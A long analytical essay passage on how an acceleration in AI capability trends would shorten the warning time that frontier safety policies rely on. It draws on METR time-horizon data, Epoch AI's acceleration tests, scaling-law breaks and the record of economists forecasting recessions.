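Anthropic also tested every three months, which gave more warning than the compute rule at these growth rates. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months, so 6.8 months remain even if the alert goes unnoticed for three. At 81-fold growth, the buffer lasts 4.9 months, leaving 1.9. The compute rule would trigger the next test sooner only if effective compute grew more than 256-fold a year.

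Ninefold may be too low an estimate of how much effective compute grows in a normal year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, collects three estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly threefold to fourfold a year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that effective compute grows 15- to 20-fold a year. At that pace, it grows by the factor of 1.5 in 1.6 to 1.8 months.

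The efficiency figure is the less certain of the two. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, based on how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, so the 60-fold figure probably overstates how fast the most capable models gain efficiency. If it applied to them, the factor of 1.5 would last less than a month.

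The uncertainty affects the test dates too, because a company can count its chips but has to estimate the gain in efficiency. In 2023 Anthropic proposed estimating it by tracking how capabilities scaled, for example by measuring a model's error in predicting unfamiliar text. But a model can become much better at using tools while that error barely changes. By 2025 Anthropic was measuring fine-tuning and similar improvements by calendar time, in six-month periods, because it had no more precise measure of their effect.

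A compute rule fails when each unit of effective compute starts to bring a larger gain in dangerous capability, because the buffer runs out earlier but the next test comes no sooner. If each doubling of effective compute brings twice the gain it used to, a sixfold buffer shrinks to the square root of six, or about 2.4-fold. This is well below the fourfold interval between tests, so a model can cross both thresholds before the next test. A gain only 30 percent larger than before would remove the whole worst-case margin.

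The calendar rule does catch this kind of speed-up. At ninefold yearly growth, a 2.4-fold rise takes 4.9 months, so testing every three months leaves 1.9 months of warning, the same as if compute growth had doubled.

### Working to an old forecast

In the example so far, the company starts work on its safeguards when it sees an alert. Many plans start from a forecast instead. Google DeepMind (2024) said it intended to forecast when models would reach its capability thresholds and to use those dates to prepare. Anthropic's first policy called for a forecast before every training run, but only to inform its leaders and others with a stake in the decision.

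Suppose a company expects its model to reach the capability threshold in 18 months. The safeguards take six months, so it plans to start on them in month 12. If the pace of progress immediately doubles, the model will reach the threshold in month 9. If the company keeps to its plan, it will finish the safeguards in month 18, nine months late.

Regular testing prevents part of this delay. With the nine-month buffer and tests every three months, the model passes the alert threshold after 4.5 months, and a test detects this by month 7.5. If the company drops its old plan and starts work that day, the safeguards are ready in month 13.5, which is 4.5 months late. This is the mechanical loss in the formula, and it occurs even though the company reacts instantly. The other 4.5 months of delay are a planning loss, caused by trusting an outdated forecast.

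A company can reduce the mechanical loss without noticing the bend if it already has a larger buffer or tests more often. The planning loss continues until somebody revises the plan, and it grows the further away the threshold was forecast to be. If the forecast had put the threshold three years away, the original plan would have finished 18 months late, while the mechanical loss would still have been 4.5 months.

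To avoid both losses in the 18-month example, the company would have to start work by month 3. The model would not yet have reached the alert threshold, so the company would have to recognise the bend from the trend alone. Anterola and colleagues would measure a speed-up over at least three months, so a company that used their method and began measuring at once would get its answer in month 3 at the earliest, just as the deadline for starting work arrived.

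### Where the formula is too simple

Real tests sometimes miss what they are looking for. The US Naval Air Systems Command has a formula for this, which Reliabilityweb explains. If each inspection has a probability θ of finding a fault, and the acceptable chance of missing it altogether is P, the number of inspections needed before the fault becomes a failure is

n = ln P / ln(1 − θ).

In Reliabilityweb's example, loosening bolts could bring down a structure within two years. Each inspection has a 90% chance of finding the problem, and the owner accepts a one in 100,000 chance of missing it altogether. Meeting that limit takes five inspections, one every 0.4 years. The usual rule, inspecting at half the P-F interval, would put inspections a year apart.

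A speed-up leaves fewer chances to find an alert. Suppose each capability test has an 80 percent chance of revealing one. At the old pace, three tests fall within the nine-month buffer, and the chance that all of them miss is 0.8 percent. If the pace doubles, the buffer shrinks to 4.5 months and is equally likely to contain one test or two, so the average chance that every test misses rises to 12 percent. Even that figure is optimistic because it treats the misses as independent, whereas testers who lack the right scaffolding in January will probably still lack it in April.

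Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if a full assessment could not show that the model was far enough below it. This works like an extra buffer that widens as the tests become less conclusive, but it also causes more false alarms.

The formula is too pessimistic about companies that prepare early. Anthropic was already working on its next level of safeguards when it published its first policy. If a company has finished four of the six months' work before the alert, it has two months' work left. With capabilities advancing at double the pace, it has 1.5 months to do that work, so it falls only half a month short. But some of the work may be impossible to do in advance. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, though it warns that the company may not decide on the specific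 measures until the model gets there.

A general speed-up also shortens the buffers for several dangers at once, and the same people may have to respond to all of them. Suppose one team prepares two sets of safeguards, one after the other, for capability thresholds that are six months apart at the old pace. Each set takes six months to prepare. With tests every three months and a nine-month buffer before each capability threshold, the team can finish both sets on time. If the pace doubles as the model reaches the first alert threshold, the capability thresholds come only three months apart. In the worst case, the first set is then 4.5 months late and the second is 7.5 months late, because the team is still working on the first set when the model crosses the second capability threshold.

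## What counts as a bend, and whether AI trends have bent

The warning-time formula assumes the speed-up factor is known, but a company has to estimate it from a few test scores. A surprisingly high score may mean that progress has sped up for good, or it may mean something less serious. The table shows six ways the scores could have developed in the January case. Each row shows the company's best score so far at the start of the month, and every row follows a gain of 5 points in December.

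| Pattern | January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| Outlier | 60 | 70 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| One-off jump | 60 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Bend | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Accelerating growth | 60 | 67 | 77 | 91 | 110 | 137 |
| Stretched scale | 60 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 |

An outlier is one unusually strong model, and the models after it follow the old trend. After a one-off jump, later models keep the gain but progress returns to 5 points a month. After a bend, the pace stays at 10 points a month. When growth accelerates continuously, the monthly gain keeps rising, here by about 40 percent each month. In the last row, the models improve at the old pace, but for two months the same improvement adds twice as many points to the test score.

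In February, the scores in the five unusual rows are within three points of each other. The bend and the stretched scale still have identical scores on March 1, when a model that has really improved at the doubled pace reaches the capability threshold of 80. In April, the bend and accelerating growth are only one point apart. A company that tests every three months sees only the January and April columns, and an April score of 90 could come from a bend or from a single 15-point jump.

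After a jump, the company can shift its forecasts a few months earlier and otherwise keep them, but after a bend it has to replace them.

### How a yardstick can create a bend

Any benchmark with a ceiling distorts how progress looks. Suppose a model improves steadily, so that its odds of answering a question correctly quadruple each quarter. Its quarterly scores might be 2, 6, 20, 50, 80, 94 and 98 percent. Progress seems to accelerate until the model gets half the questions right, and then to slow.

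Changing the set of tasks can also change the slope. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimates rose by 55 percent for GPT-5 and 11 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models have not changed.

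Some scoring rules hide gradual gains until they are nearly complete. A dispute over "emergent abilities" centred on this possibility. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues used the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models, appear in larger ones and cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost every three-digit sum wrong, but a version with 13 billion parameters did much better.

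Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden improvements were often caused by the scoring. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a ten-digit answer rises steadily from 50 to 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1 to 0.6, 2.8, 10.7 and 35 percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, most of the sudden improvement disappeared.

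Later work supported parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their general prediction error fell below a certain point, even under smoother scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Charlie Snell and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning small models on a task made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, this made it possible to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That is the same factor as Anthropic's original testing interval, but the study used ordinary language benchmarks and did not test dangerous capabilities.

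A sudden rise under all-or-nothing scoring may still be a real danger. If a cyberattack needs all ten of its steps to succeed, the attacker's chance of success climbs as steeply as the all-or-nothing score. Partial credit makes a better alert threshold because it rises earlier, but the all-or-nothing score is closer to the capability threshold.

### Why old data reveal little about the new slope

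Researchers often describe AI progress with scaling laws, which are smooth curves relating a model's error to its size or training computation. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a curve that can change slope. With a single break, it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here y is the error, x is the computation and a is the floor below which the error cannot fall. The break is at x = d. On a logarithmic chart, the error above the floor falls with slope c₀ before the break and c₀ + c₁ after it. A smaller f makes the break sharper.

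Well before the break, x/d is small and the expression in brackets is almost exactly 1, whatever the value of c₁. Suppose f is 0.2 and c₁ is 0.5. When computation is half its value at the break, the error above the floor is only 0.3 percent lower than the old curve predicts, which nobody would notice. When computation is twice its value at the break, the error is 30 percent lower. More data from before the break would make the estimate of the old slope more precise but add almost no information about the new one. Forecasters can predict the trend after a break only if the break is gradual enough to have begun in the data they already have.

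*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a straight line to the index scores of the best models up to the start of September 2024 and extends it for a year. The line falls slightly below the scores that models actually reached. The paper deliberately uses the least favourable cutoff date, just as reasoning models arrived. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and every model that raised the top score after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

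A forecast from January 2026 fell behind even faster. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the best model's 50 percent time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she had added some time in case the recent pace was faster. Weeks later, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative, although she did not take the exact figure literally.

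### METR's time horizons

METR's first time-horizon study, published in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This exponential trend fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The study also noted a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every four months. By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

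Using the revised tasks of January 2026, METR estimated shorter doubling times. Its estimate for the period since 2023 is 131 days, with a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days. That is just below the interval of 162 to 223 days estimated with the old tasks for the whole period since 2019. The 89-day estimate for the period since 2024 has no published interval and is based on fewer models.

Single measurements are much less certain. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because it succeeded at most of METR's tasks and few remained to show where its limit was. METR (2026) examined how far its own choices affected the estimate and found some large effects:

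- Using only the tasks it had never made public reduced the horizon from 12 hours to about 7. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Other reasonable curves reduced recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent. METR's usual curve has to fit easy and hard tasks together, so an occasional failure on an easy task flattens it. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.
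- Errors in the human times probably inflate the top scores. Four-fifths of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and the tasks that seem longest are likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent.

These errors are large for a single model but affect the trend much less. A 30 percent overestimate amounts to about half a doubling, or six to seven weeks of progress at the 89-day pace. The doubling time was about 97 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with a one-hour horizon, and Opus 4.6 a year later. Using the lower figure from the private tasks, it was about 122 days. It would return to the old seven months only if Sonnet's true horizon were near the top of its uncertainty range and Opus's were near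 the bottom.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reran METR's analysis, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a large systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a pattern that might change the doubling time.

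Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a more serious distortion of the trend. He let results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems determine how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on how long it takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. A model's time horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

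This is a real example of a stretched scale. The best models entered that range with GPT-4 in 2023, at about 3.5 minutes, and had left it by early 2025, so the stretching may have exaggerated the apparent speed-up in 2024. If the stretching explained all of the speed-up, growth should have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, but it continued at roughly 100 days per doubling.

### Epoch AI's tests for a break

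The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a separate check because it isn't based on how long tasks take humans. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated the capabilities of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then fitted two straight lines to the best scores, estimating from the data where the slope changed. The break came in April 2024, when progress on the paper's original scale rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That ratio of 1.95 narrowly missed the paper's standard for an acceleration, which was 2. The standard was not especially strict, since the method also found accelerations in an average of 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none.

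Epoch AI later reported the same break on the index's public scale, where growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. It had extended the data back to December 2021 but warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. If those early scores are too high, the slope before the break is underestimated and the speed-up looks larger than it was. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40 percent in METR's series, starting in October 2024.

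Reasoning models could have caused the break in the index, even though OpenAI released its first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. A one-off jump in scores can make the estimated break earlier than the actual change. If the first reasoning models scored J points above the old trend and scores then rose by 15 points a year instead of 8, two lines fitted to the scores would meet J/(15 − 8) years before the jump. A jump of three points would move the estimated break from September back to April.

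Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gives some support to this explanation. It compared eight possible curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of progress. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, and repeated this with each new data point. Testing on later data matters because a more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, whether or not it predicts later data well.

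Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index Epoch built from mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch also checked that the result did not come simply from companies releasing models more often, which can make progress look faster.

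But on each measure, several continuously accelerating curves predicted about as well. The public data therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether the trend bent or growth is still accelerating.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first series, as read by ryan_greenblatt | Doubles in 210 days | Doubles in 135 days (2025) | 1.6 |
| METR's revised series | Doubles in 196 days (since 2019) | Doubles in 89 days (since 2024) | 2.2 |
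| METR's revised series, Epoch AI's break | Before October 2024 | After October 2024 | 1.4 |
| ECI, public scale | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | 1.9 |

The estimates from METR's data alone range from 1.4 to 2.2, depending on which models are included and where the comparison begins. With tests every three months and a six-month response time, the warning-time formula gives a worst-case warning of 3.4 months at 1.4 and 1.1 months at 2.2.

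### Measurements that show less of a speed-up

On Epoch's fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, a single straight line predicted best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers' recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the data might not have revealed a break even if there was one.

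The measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR broadened its own tests in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results as evidence about how far models might speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, for example, METR's staff considered none of them useful. These results cannot show whether judgement is improving faster than before, because that would require comparable scores from earlier models.

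*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the extrapolations with figures from inside AI companies. Naam converts models' ECI scores into time horizons at 80 percent success and gets horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap that large is a good reason not to read benchmark horizons as forecasts of what models can do at work, but it does not show that progress is steady, because a lower trend line can be just as steep. As evidence about the slope, Naam notes that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. That period is only a few months, and he compares the growth with forecasts of very fast growth, not with the pace before 2024.

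### Competing explanations for the faster pace

The simplest explanation is that reasoning models put progress on a steeper line. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where success is easy to check, which would explain why progress sped up in programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML. If the explanation is right, the pace should stay near 15 points a year on the index, and tasks without checkable answers should lag until developers find a way to reward success on them.

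The same training could also have sped up progress only temporarily. Developers started with very little reinforcement learning and could expand it much faster than their total computation. Suppose it began at 1 percent of training computation and its share grew tenfold a year. It would reach 10 percent after one year and 100 percent after two. From then on, it could grow only as fast as the total, and progress would fall back toward 8 points a year. Models would keep the gains, so the record would eventually look like a one-off jump spread over two or three years.

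Results from 2025 give this explanation only limited support. ryan_greenblatt judged that year's progress to be about 50 percent faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Some people had expected the expansion of reinforcement learning to produce very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. The clearest test would be to follow the index after reinforcement learning stops growing as a share of computation, but developers rarely publish that share.

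AI may also be speeding up AI research, though this can't explain the break of 2024. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of overall progress. Progress comes from more computation as well as better algorithms, so doubling its pace through algorithms alone means finding algorithmic improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter about equally, researchers' effective labour has to grow by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of about six minutes, and models like it were not multiplying researchers' effective labour by four.

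AI labour more plausibly explains a second speed-up, which began around October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress there had roughly doubled, and attributed most of the change to AI. If AI labour is the cause, better models should speed up work on their successors, so the pace should keep rising even if computation grows no faster than before. Companies with the strongest internal models should also speed up first. A steady pace after the initial increase would be evidence against strong feedback, but AI could still be helping, because each improvement may take more work to find than the last.

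Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that the two causes can operate together. Some of the recent gain came from AI progress becoming easier, as it did when reinforcement learning began to work well, and some came from AI adding to the research labour. A chart of capability scores cannot separate the two causes, because both make the line steeper. Separating them would require records of how much labour and computation went into each advance, and AI companies keep most of those records internal.

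## How far ahead economists have predicted recessions

Economists' record with recessions shows how often experienced forecasters predict a change in trend. A recession is a broad fall in economic activity that lasts more than a few months. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, sets the official dates using monthly figures such as employment, income and production. Most countries have no such committee, so researchers who compare many countries usually count any year in which inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP) fell as a recession.

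The forecast horizon is the time from a forecast to the end of the period it covers. If a bank forecasts growth for 2009 in April 2008, its horizon is 21 months, counting April. If it forecasts 2009 growth again in October 2009, the horizon is only three months, and most of the year has already passed.

### The record in 63 countries

One country has too few recessions for reliable statistics, so *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts* (Loungani, 2000) pooled many countries. It used the average predictions in Consensus Forecasts, a publication that surveys banks and other analysts. The version published in 2001 covered 72 recession years up to 1999. Loungani (2001) wrote in *How Clear is the Crystal Ball?* that recessions "generally arrive before the forecast". *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* (Loungani and Trehan, 2002) reports that in April of the year before the recession, the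 average forecast was for growth in 70 of the 72 cases. The exceptions were Russia and Ukraine in 1996. Even in October of the recession year itself, the average forecast showed a fall in output in only 50 cases.

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) repeated the exercise for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Together, these countries had 153 recession years and 1,153 years without a recession. The average forecasts in the table are calculated from the paper's figures.

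| Date of the forecast | Average growth forecast for recession years | Recession years forecast, of 153 | False alarms, of 1,153 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 3.0 percent | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 2.0 percent | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | −0.8 percent | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | −2.4 percent | 118 | 33 |
| What happened | −2.8 percent | 153 | |

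In 1,150 of the 1,306 cases, the consensus forecast made in April of the year before was right about whether output would fall. Someone who never forecast a recession would have been right in 1,153. The few recession forecasts were still somewhat informative, since 5 of the 13 (38 percent) came true, while only 12 percent of all cases were recessions.

Official forecasters did no better. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) missed 147 of the 153 recessions at the same date. In a longer count, Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting found that the IMF had predicted four of the 469 downturns since 1988 by the spring of the year before, according to Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019).

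The 153 recession years amount to fewer than 153 separate tests, because 40 of them fell in 2009, when one financial crisis hit most of the world. Also, 47 of the 153 came straight after another recession year in the same country, as in Greece, where output fell every year from 2008 to 2013. Those years should have been easier to forecast, because the economy was often already shrinking when forecasters made their predictions. The consensus missed all 70 recession years before 2008, and all five of the early successes came in 2008 or later.

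Forecasters do notice that something is wrong. By October of the year before a recession, they had lowered their growth forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but usually only from good growth to slightly less good growth. In January 2008, the consensus forecast for US growth in 2009 was about 3 percent. It fell for nearly two years and reached the true figure of about −3 percent only at the end of 2009. Forecasts for Argentina in 2001 started at about 4 percent and fell slowly to about −4 percent.

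Sometimes forecasts start falling at an obvious point. Loungani and Trehan describe how the consensus forecast for US growth in 1991 began at 2.5 percent in January 1990 and stayed above 2 percent until Iraq invaded Kuwait that August. It then started to fall, and by the new year forecasters expected a mild recession.

### The American recession of December 2007

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has published the once-confidential forecasts its staff made as the 2007 recession approached, so the reasoning behind this failed prediction is unusually easy to follow.

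By the autumn of 2007, house prices were falling and banks were reporting large losses on mortgages. In the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2007), from the end of October, all 17 officials still expected the economy to grow by 1.6 to 2.6 percent over 2008. Thirteen of them thought growth was more likely to fall short of their forecast than to beat it.

Private forecasters agreed. The Survey of Professional Forecasters is the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly poll of about 50 economists. In November 2007, its median forecast was for 2.5 percent growth in 2008, according to the New York Fed's *FRBNY Blackbook* (2007), a confidential briefing. CBS News reported the same month that about three-fifths of the business economists in another survey put the chance of a recession starting within a year at less than one in three.

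| Date of the forecast | Forecaster | Growth over 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | Fed officials, without the three highest and three lowest | 2.5 to 2.75 percent |
| October 2007 | New York Fed staff | 2.6 percent |
| November 2007 | Survey of Professional Forecasters, median | 2.5 percent |
| December 2007 | New York Fed staff | 2.3 percent |
| December 2007 | Federal Reserve Board staff | 1.3 percent |
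| January 2008 | Federal Reserve Board staff | 1.0 percent |
| Outcome, as estimated in 2011 | | −3.3 percent |

In the December 7 briefing, New York Fed economists judged the chance of two consecutive quarters of falling output in 2008 to be "very high", yet their central forecast remained growth of 2.3 percent. They did not forecast a recession because employment was still growing and new claims for unemployment benefit didn't show the pattern usually seen when a recession starts.

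Four days later David Stockton, head of research at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, presented his staff's forecast to the committee that sets interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve (2007) transcript, the staff expected an economy that "avoids recession" but grows slowly. Stockton himself raised the best objection, which was that slow growth might just be the average of two possible futures, a rebound and a recession. He thought something in between was more plausible, and he tested this against two earlier episodes.

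In late 1998 the staff expected financial turmoil to slow the economy, but by March 1999 they had dropped that forecast because the data stayed strong. In the autumn of 2000 they made the opposite mistake. Manufacturers were telling them about collapsing orders, but the official figures looked healthy, so the staff forecast slow growth when a recession was about to begin. In December 2007 the data and the reports from businesses both pointed to nothing worse than a slowdown. The staff argued carefully from that evidence, but by the official dating the recession began that month.

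*Forecast update* (Stockton, 2008) trimmed the forecast for 2008 to 1.0 percent on January 9. The next day the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, said the Fed was "not currently forecasting a recession" (Dimsdale, 2008, *Fed appears ready for another cut*). By then forecasters at most of the big Wall Street banks thought a recession had probably begun.

Forecasters in February's Survey of Professional Forecasters expected growth of 0.7 percent in the first quarter and 1.3 percent in the second, Derby reports in *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession*. But they also put the chance of a fall in output at 47 and 43 percent for those two quarters, according to The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth*. The growth forecasts alone did not show that they thought a fall was almost as likely as not.

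Forecasters did much worse at predicting how deep the Great Recession would be. Late in 2008, the Survey of Professional Forecasters changed its fourth-quarter forecast from growth of 0.7 percent to a fall of 2.9 percent between consecutive editions, as The Bond Buyer's *Professional Forecasters See 14-Month Recession* reports. *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011) reviews the New York Fed's own forecasts. Based on errors from 1986 to 2006, its October 2007 forecast for growth in 2008 had about a 70 percent chance of being within 1.3 percentage points of the actual figure. It missed by 5.9 points. Part of that error appeared only when the official figures were revised, because the first estimates showed only a mild fall in output over 2008. Unemployment figures are hardly ever revised, and the staff's unemployment forecasts were just as far off. In April 2008 they underestimated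 the unemployment rate at the end of 2009 by 4.4 percentage points, or more than six million people.

Some people did better. Potter credits the economist Nouriel Roubini, who doubted that the calm of the preceding decades would last, with a much more accurate sense of what could go wrong. But with so many forecasters, a few will usually be right, and in 2007 it was hard to know which ones to believe.

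### The yield curve and the recession that did not come

Financial markets tend to make the opposite mistake, predicting recessions that don't happen. In 1966 the economist Paul Samuelson joked that falling share prices had predicted nine of the last five American recessions. The bond market has a better record.

A government normally pays a higher interest rate to borrow for ten years than for three months. The yield curve plots these rates against the length of the loan, and it inverts when the short-term rate rises above the long-term one. An inversion usually means that investors expect short-term rates to fall, as they do when a central bank tries to revive a weak economy. It also tends to happen after the central bank has raised short-term rates, which can help cause a recession.

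The yield curve inverted, with three-month interest rates rising above ten-year rates, before every US recession from 1969 to 2020. The main false alarm was in 1966, when the curve inverted and growth slowed but no recession followed. A simple model that uses only the gap between long-term and short-term rates has predicted US recessions a few quarters ahead better than professional forecasters have. This is puzzling because the forecasters can see the gap too. In December 2007, the New York Fed's economists calculated from past inversions that the next few months were the most likely time for a recession. They raised their estimate of the risk but kept their central forecast for growth well above zero.

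Still, the yield curve is a poor guide to when a recession will start. It inverted about eight months before the recession of 2001 and about 16 months before the one that began in December 2007. It inverted again in March 2019, 11 months before the next recession, but that was probably luck, because the cause was a pandemic that bond traders could not have foreseen.

In 2022 economists' forecasts finally matched the yield curve, and both pointed to a recession. Inflation was the highest in four decades, and the Fed was raising interest rates quickly. The ten-year Treasury rate fell below the three-month rate that October and stayed below it for most of the next two years. Scott Sumner, writing for Econlib in October 2023, recalls that economists' consensus forecast was a recession in 2023, and that a Bloomberg headline on October 17, 2022, put the chance at 100 percent.

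The recession did not come, and the US economy grew in 2023, 2024 and 2025. More than three years passed between the inversion and the end of 2025, about twice as long as the wait before the 2007 recession. A recession will happen eventually, but counting it as a success for the 2022 signal would make the signal impossible to refute. Forecasters can similarly avoid ever missing a recession by predicting one constantly and staying vague about the date, as Bloomberg News points out.

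Inflation is one plausible reason for the false signal. Investors in 2022 could expect short-term rates to fall because inflation would, without expecting the economy to shrink. But most of the earlier inversions also came when the Fed was fighting inflation, so forecasters would have found this explanation harder to rely on at the time than it is to give in hindsight.

Sumner argues that economists failed to forecast any of the recent American recessions, and that the one recession they did forecast never happened. This is a harsh summary, but the false alarm suggests that caution alone does not explain the misses, since economists who were simply too cautious to predict a recession should not have predicted this one.

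### Why forecasters miss the turn

Part of economists' poor record on recessions comes from reporting average forecasts. If there is a 30 percent chance that output will fall by 2 percent and a 70 percent chance that it will grow by 3 percent, the average forecast is growth of 1.5 percent. In this example, the average drops below zero only when the chance of recession passes 60 percent, and because recessions are rare, it takes very strong evidence to justify odds that high. A forecaster can therefore miss a recession without having misjudged the odds. The February 2008 survey fits this explanation well, since forecasters gave a 47 percent chance of a fall in output but still predicted modest growth. The explanation doesn't excuse the odds given by the New York Fed's staff, who put the chance of a recession as deep as the real one at no more than 15 percent until the autumn of 2008.

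The same tendency to predict near-average growth makes forecasters look accurate when an economy recovers. Loungani and Trehan report that in 26 industrialised countries, forecasts made in April of the year before a recovery were off by 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for recessions. Forecasters generally assume that next year will be normal, which is correct after a short recession but wrong before any recession. The assumption was also wrong in Britain in 1991, when forecasters recognised that the economy was shrinking but expected growth in 1992. The recession continued into 1992, and they accepted this only in the middle of that year.

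A second explanation is that forecasters revise their forecasts too slowly. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test for this in 1987. If forecasters use everything they know each time, their April revision should not help predict their October revision. But An and colleagues found that for every percentage point the consensus moved between October and April, it moved a further 0.35 points in the same direction over the next six months.

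Forecasters do revise their forecasts too slowly, but the delay is too small to explain their errors before recessions. Between April and October of the year before a recession, the consensus growth forecast fell by about one percentage point. If forecasters had immediately cut it by another 0.35 points, it would still have been about 4.5 points too high. The delay also seems to be smaller in recession years. An and colleagues could not detect it with confidence in those years, though 153 cases could easily be too few to detect a modest effect.

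Forecasters may also have reasons not to predict a recession. A false alarm is embarrassing, but economists rarely lose their jobs for missing a recession that everyone else missed too. Gary Shilling, a private forecaster, complained that "Most economists are paid to be cheerleaders." There is also some statistical evidence that forecasters herd. Loungani and Trehan cite a study of three countries which found that individual forecasters relied heavily on the previous month's consensus.

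But several facts are hard to explain by incentives. The IMF doesn't have Wall Street's customers, yet its errors match the private sector's almost exactly. Stockton's staff wrote for a closed committee and still forecast that the economy would avoid recession, though they too had a reputation to protect internally. Forecasters also miss booms. An and colleagues found that in years when a country's growth was far above its average, the consensus forecast for that year was still about 1.5 points too low in December. They take this as evidence that forecasters mostly lack information, since forecasters aren't reluctant to predict good news. And in 2022 economists were willing to predict a recession once their peers were doing so too.

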